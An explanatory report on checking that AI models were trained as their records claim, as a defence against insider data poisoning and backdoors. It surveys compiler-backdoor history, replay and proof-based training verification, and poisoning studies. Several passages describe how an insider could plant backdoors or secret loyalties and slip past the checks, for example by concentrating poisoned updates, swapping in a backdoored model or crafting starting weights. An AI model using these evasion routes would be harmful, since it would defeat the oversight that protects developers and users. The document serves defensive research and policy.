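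Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a doctored training record misleads auditors. One team would plant a behaviour in a model and alter the training record to hide it. A second team would audit the model with the doctored record, and a third would audit the model alone. If the second team did worse than the third, certifiers would know that records can mislead auditors. If it did better, the forgery probably left inconsistencies that auditors could learn to look for. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

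No one has tested these audits on the full training records of a leading commercial model, either. The largest model in Lamerton and Roger's study had 32 billion weights, and the three they paired with data monitoring had 7 billion. Draganov and colleagues included GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, but used a fine-tuning set of about 52,000 examples. The developer of a leading model would have to keep records of several stages of training, starting with an enormous amount of public text. If the monitor's 2% false-alarm rate held for that text, it would wrongly flag 20 million documents in every billion, while an attacker may need to plant only about 250.

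## Checking how a model was trained

An insider may be able to edit the training record, so an auditor needs a way to check it against the finished model. Software engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s. People review source code, but a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs, and an attacker can interfere with that translation.

### Thompson's compiler

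In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to plant a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

Thompson changed a compiler's source so that the compiler added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the source would have noticed, so he made another change. Compilers usually compile their own next version, and the second change detected this and copied both changes into the result. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting compiler and restored the original source. The source of both programs was then clean, but every new compiler built from it with the installed one still carried both changes, and every login program it compiled accepted the password.

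Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had taken the idea from Karger and Schell's Air Force critique of Multics, though he could no longer identify the source.

Reading the source would not have revealed this backdoor, and recompiling would have put it back. Wheeler's doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), described a way to detect it. Suppose an engineer distrusts compiler A but has its source code and an unrelated compiler B.

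1. The engineer uses B to compile A's source. The result is a new compiler that should behave like A, although its machine code looks different because B translates in its own way.
2. The engineer uses the new compiler to compile A's source again.
3. The engineer compares the output with A.

If A has no hidden changes, and its makers built it by compiling its source with A itself, the two files match bit for bit, because the same translation rules have processed the same text. If A carries Thompson's changes, the files differ unless B carries them too. The engineer only has to believe that nobody has put this trick into both compilers, and doesn't have to trust B otherwise. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including one with a deliberate backdoor.

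A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to read the source to find out whether it is harmless.

### Repeating a build or trusting a signature

Comparing files bit for bit works only if compiling the same source always gives the same file. It often doesn't, because build tools insert the current time or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Over the past decade or so, projects such as Debian Linux have removed many of these differences. Where a build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it and compare checksums, a check that could have exposed the SolarWinds intruders.

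Companies that keep their source code secret can't let the public repeat their builds, but they can publish a signed record of which source was used, which service built it and how. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021, grades such records. Level 1 requires a record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose code it builds. No level involves repeating the build, so a customer has to trust the build service. If intruders control that service, it may sign false records.

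AI developers have the same two options. They can let someone repeat part of the training or have something trustworthy sign a statement about it.

### Why a training run is harder to repeat

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares open-source software with language models whose developers publish everything, including the weights, data and training code. It concludes that users of such a model still have to trust its developer, because outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

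Cost is one obstacle to checking a model's training by repeating it. Published estimates for training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, range from $60 million to $120 million, and few organisations own enough suitable chips.

The other obstacle is that repeating the training honestly gives different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the large number, it gets 1,000.4, rounds to 1,000, adds 0.4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A training chip does thousands of additions in parallel and combines the results in the order they finish, which varies from run to run. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so small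 differences accumulate. A mismatch between the final weights of two complete runs is therefore not evidence of cheating.

An auditor could tolerate small differences in the weights, as in proof-of-learning, an early scheme in which auditors retrain segments of a run. But an attacker could exploit this tolerance, because a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights. Zingg and colleagues judge proof-of-learning too fragile to give real guarantees.

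Engineers can also force the chips to work in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this slows training by 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. A fixed order is much harder to enforce with some ways of splitting a larger model across chips, and the available settings reduce communication speed between chips by 64–89%.

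A third approach lets an auditor use different chips from the trainer's. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer computes in higher precision than necessary and stores its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. This takes extra time and a lot of storage, and everyone has to trust the auditor, who must see the weights. Zingg and colleagues report that this kind of checking has worked for models with about a billion weights, but not yet at the scale of leading models.

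### Commit and replay

Auditors don't have to repeat a whole run. They can have the trainer commit to a record of every update and then repeat a few that the trainer could not predict. The method in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) works like this:

1. Before training, the developer registers the starting weights and a fingerprint of the code that performs one update. A fingerprint here is a kind of checksum.
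2. Before each update, the recording software logs fingerprints of the current weights and of the batch of data that the update will use.
3. After the update, it logs a fingerprint of the new weights.
4. It uses everything logged so far to calculate an unpredictable number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it repeats the update from a saved copy and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain.

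The order of steps 3 and 4 matters most because a trainer who wants to falsify an update has to log the false entry before finding out whether the software will repeat that update. The fingerprint after each update must also match the one before the next update, and the finished model must match a fingerprint in the chain. The trainer therefore can't quietly change the weights between updates or deliver a different model.

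If the software repeats each update with probability *q*, a trainer who falsifies *k* updates goes undetected with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With *q* = 0.01 and 250 false updates, that is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of catching the trainer is about 92%. That chance reaches 99% at 459 false updates. A single false update has only a 1% chance of being repeated.

| False updates | Caught if 1% are repeated | Caught if 5% are repeated | Caught if 10% are repeated |
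|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of updates in the run. Repeating 1% of the updates protects a run of a million as well as a run of ten thousand, provided the attacker has to falsify the same number in both.

How many updates an attacker must falsify depends on the attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents can implant a simple backdoor. An insider who put them into 250 separate updates while logging clean data would face the 92% chance of detection. Packing them into fewer updates would lower that chance. But Souly and colleagues also found that models needed more poisoned examples when many of them came in the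 same batch, and they suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of poisoned updates in a row. If 50 poisoned updates were enough, the insider would escape detection 61% of the time at the 1% checking rate.

Replaying randomly chosen training updates is weakest against a single large change, which it would probably miss. For example, an insider could train a backdoored copy of the model elsewhere and log its weights as the result of one ordinary update. An auditor who also replayed every update that changed the weights unusually much would be far more likely to catch this, because a normal update moves each weight only slightly.

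### How Training Witnesses performed

Storing the weights after every update would be impractical. One copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a run of a million updates would fill 810,000 terabytes. Liu and Sharma avoid this by repeating an update immediately, so the software can delete the saved copy moments later.

Taking a fingerprint of all the weights at every update would be slow. Liu and Sharma's method instead multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and takes a fingerprint of the much smaller result. Some changes to the weights don't affect this result, but Liu and Sharma prove that an attacker would have to alter a great many weights to make such a change, which makes it easier to spot in a replay.

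They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In two-chip runs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The overhead is lowest in such runs because chips that are already waiting for each other's data lose little time to extra copying. Anyone can check the finished record on one ordinary processor core.

For the main security test, Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed training sequences without logging the change, and repeated 1% of updates. Detection closely matched the theory, and they call it near-certain for any amount of data that could poison a model. This is slightly generous, because an insider working for a foreign intelligence service might accept an 8% chance of escape. In another test, they searched for changes to an honestly trained model with 100 million weights that would alter its behaviour but not its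 fingerprint. The fingerprint check detected every altered model they report.

The software that keeps the log, chooses which updates to repeat and holds the signing keys runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma ship it as a deliberately scrambled program, and the whole method depends on their assumption that the trainer can't imitate it, copy parts of it or modify it without breaking the record.

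This is a lot to assume, because white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its user can't extract the keys inside, has a poor history. Liu and Sharma cite a 2003 paper that applied the idea to AES, a standard encryption method. A year later, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi showed in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* how to recover the key. An insider at an AI company might have months and plenty of computing power to take the program apart. Liu and Sharma describe a safer version that proves mathematically that the program did what it was supposed to do, but they chose the scrambled one because it is faster. Running the program on a separate computer under an auditor's control would remove much of the difficulty, if the developer let the auditor see the weights.

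### Checking part of every update

*Pots* (short for Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking part of every update. After each update, the trainer gives the auditor the new weights, the data and the settings. The auditor starts from the same old weights, freezes the earlier layers and repeats the update for the last layers only. If the result differs from the trainer's by more than a threshold, the auditor rejects the update. The threshold comes from honest runs, which show how much results normally vary because of hardware.

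This takes about a third as long as the training step, and the auditor can reject a bad update before training continues. It therefore protects against a single false update, which random replay usually misses. One false update can matter in fine-tuning. Seddik and colleagues tested this by poisoning 10% of a batch in a single update to a model with about a billion weights. Afterwards the model refused 56% of legitimate requests that contained the trigger and 8% of those without it, though the results varied widely between runs.

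The protocol also has gaps that the random method doesn't. The auditor checks only the last layers because these reacted most strongly to the two kinds of backdoor that Seddik and colleagues studied, one that makes a model refuse harmless requests and one that makes it accept harmful ones. An insider who updated the last layers honestly but tampered with earlier ones might pass. The auditor can check more layers, but the computation needed then approaches that of repeating the training.

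The experiments also used small models and small batches. Each batch held 16,384 tokens, so 10% is about 1,640 tokens, roughly the length of one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. In a batch of 4 million tokens, the same document would make up 0.04%. Its effect on the last layers could be too small to distinguish from ordinary hardware variation unless the trainer had forced the chips to work in a fixed order.

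### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Both methods require the developer to show its weights and data to somebody, or to trust a program that sees them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a checker verify that someone carried out a computation correctly, without repeating the computation or seeing the private numbers that went into it.

Proofs of training have required enormous amounts of computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, mention a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one update of a small image-recognition network. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, another system needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite an estimate that proving a full run would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, the proof for one day of training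 would take the same machines nearly 1,400 years.

Much of the computation needed for these proofs comes from converting the arithmetic. The proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, but training chips round their results, so the developer must first translate the model into a different form. The proof therefore covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the arithmetic the chips actually perform, but only for randomly chosen steps. The developer would publish fingerprints of its data, starting weights and training plan, then of selected intermediate results throughout the run. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would repeat it on its own machines and use a small verified program to prove that the results matched the published fingerprints.

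Since the developer produces all of these fingerprints itself, it could in principle invent a consistent account of a run that never happened. They therefore propose that an auditor install a device to record the traffic between the computers during training, which the developer's account would have to match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes collecting evidence with network devices, but would check it mainly by re-running samples on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

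Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, and that a working demonstration is about three years away. Nobody has built the whole system, and they list 13 open problems. The design does not cover training across several data centres or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text and include many leading open models. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, which matters to a certifier concerned with implants because an insider could interfere at that stage too.

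Liang and colleagues report much faster proofs, but these certify a finished model's test score rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them without revealing its weights. Counting only the main operations, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs like this one, which certify a property of the result, from proofs that each training update followed the rules.

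The method that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training supplies product evidence. It requires the developer to commit to a model before seeing the auditor's questions, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. But a backdoor would already be in the model by then, and it would stay dormant unless one of the questions contained the trigger.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

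Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly which program ran. If a developer trained a model this way, a customer could check the signature instead of repeating any of the training. The statement is much like a signed build record, except that the chip signs it instead of a build service.

Zingg and colleagues note that researchers have shown this to work only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. The customer also still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has found a way into the sealed area. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make such chips, which is awkward for an agreement between rival countries. They expect new hardware designed for verification to take six to ten years.

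| Method | What it checks | Scale so far | Cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | 1% of updates, at random | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory | A scrambled program that nobody can forge |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Last layers, at every update | 1.5 billion weights | About a third of each step's time | Tampering that shows in the last layers |
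| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal | Sampled steps, in secret | Not yet built | Estimated 2–10% | A network device that sees the real traffic |
| zkLLMPoT | Test scores of the finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds at the largest size | Questions that reveal the problem |
| Attested hardware | Which program ran | Small models and fine-tuning | Depends on the chips | The chip's manufacturer |

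### A faithful record of poisoned data

Even if all of this works perfectly and a certifier knows exactly which documents a model was trained on, an insider who added poisoned documents to that set and logged them truthfully would pass every check. So would a poisoned document that the developer unknowingly collected from the internet. Replay shows that the weights came from the data, as Wheeler's method shows that machine code came from its source, but neither shows that the starting material was clean.

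Software reviewers can usually read the source code, but a model's training data is far too large to read, and the poison can be a tiny part of it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. Attacks with 100 documents failed, while 250 reliably made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

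Surprisingly, larger models did not need more poisoned text, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The backdoor there made a model answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse.

For the implants that worry certifiers most, 250 documents may not be enough. Souly and colleagues chose to make models produce gibberish partly because that is easy to learn and measure. Writing subtly insecure code for one customer would be much harder to learn. They also tested a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and continued training on clean data gradually weakened it. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Their result is a warning that an attack can need very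 few documents, but the number may be different for other attacks.

Filters make poisoning harder but don't rule it out. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant about 25,000. A similar calculation by Banerjee and Aarne gives 29 million tokens, still only 0.000029% of the data they assume for a large model. An outsider might struggle to plant that much text, but an insider who knows the filter can write documents that pass it and so doesn't need to plant extra ones.

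Poisoned training data may also look harmless. In subliminal learning, which Banerjee and Aarne describe, a model with some trait generates harmless-looking data, and another model trained on this data picks up the trait. Similarly to Thompson's trick, a hidden behaviour could pass from one generation of models to the next through data in which a reviewer finds nothing wrong. The effect works only if both models derive from the same base model, so a developer could guard against this by generating its synthetic data with an unrelated model, much as Wheeler used an unrelated compiler. This may not work against other disguised poisons, such as those in Draganov and colleagues' experiments.

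Starting weights are also starting material, but Liu and Sharma's method takes them as given and checks only the training that follows. A trainer could therefore draw a network's first layer in the special way Bogdanov and colleagues describe, train the network honestly, and pass. To rule this out, the certifier would need to see that the starting weights came from a public or shared source of randomness, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

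Still, a verified record stops an insider from hiding poisoned conversations from the people who read the data. In the last section's example, 37 of 100 implants got past the reviewers, including 30 from insiders who could edit the records. If replay forced those insiders to leave their poison in the record, and the reviewers again caught 90%, about 10 of the 100 would get past. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers are far better at catching blatant poison than disguised poison.

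The record also helps after an attack. Liu and Sharma's system can show whether a given passage was in the training data, though showing that it was absent takes access to the final model and the data. If investigators found a poisoned document in one company's data, they could ask every other developer with such a record whether its models were trained on it too. Finding the culprit would be harder. Zingg and colleagues point out that a company with poisoned data can always claim that someone else poisoned it before the company collected it, and the claim may be true. A record of who added each document, and when, would narrow down who was responsible.

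### What developers are asked to do

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that the research organisation Forethought describes as rough, sorts the possible demands into three plans. Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for a different one, audits each trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B drops the record, and Plan C keeps only the audit.

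The note's author suspects that leading companies are at Plan C. An insider there could fine-tune a secretly loyal copy and replace the audited model with it, which would be easier than poisoning data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using checksums and requiring several people to approve each new deployment.

Forethought regards Plan B as a stopgap. It expects that companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time a poisoning attack could be catastrophic, because AI systems capable enough to make such attacks dangerous could also speed up the engineering work. This guess is optimistic about companies' priorities as well as about engineering, since companies under pressure could use the same systems to build their next model sooner. Forethought also suggests that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models by questioning them. Lamerton and Roger's later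 results count against this for narrow loyalties, and Forethought considers a loyalty that only a password activates very hard for audits to catch.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems and private security firms try to poison leading models. They also recommend planting known poisoned samples to see whether a developer's filters catch them. These tests of the process could give a certifier a measured catch rate where there is now mostly guesswork, although a real insider might be more inventive than the testers.

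Binding law is less detailed. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or ready-made model components. They can choose the measures, so a company might rely on access controls, audits of the finished model or both. The phrase "third parties" also fits outsiders much better than employees. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

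On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The internal controls and committee are process demands, while the auditor could provide evidence about the process or the product, depending on whether it examines procedures or models.

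| Demand | Who makes it | Status | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model | Forethought, Plans A, B and C | Proposal | Product |
| Prevent the swapping of a deployed model | Forethought, Plans A and B | Proposal | Process |
| Keep a tamper-proof record of training data | Forethought, Plan A; Banerjee and Aarne | Proposal | Process |
| Let outsiders attack the developer's defences | Banerjee and Aarne | Proposal | Tests of the process |
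| Take measures against poisoning | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applying from December 2027 at the earliest | Either |
| Internal controls, board committee | White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Process |
| External auditor | White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Either |

Developers can meet some of the demands in the table later than others. A company can audit a model years after training it and start protecting its deployed models at any time. But a tamper-proof record has to begin before the first update, because the software logs each step as it happens and nobody can add the fingerprints afterwards. Forethought gives this as a reason to find out soon whether the record is necessary, since companies would need time to build the systems that keep it.
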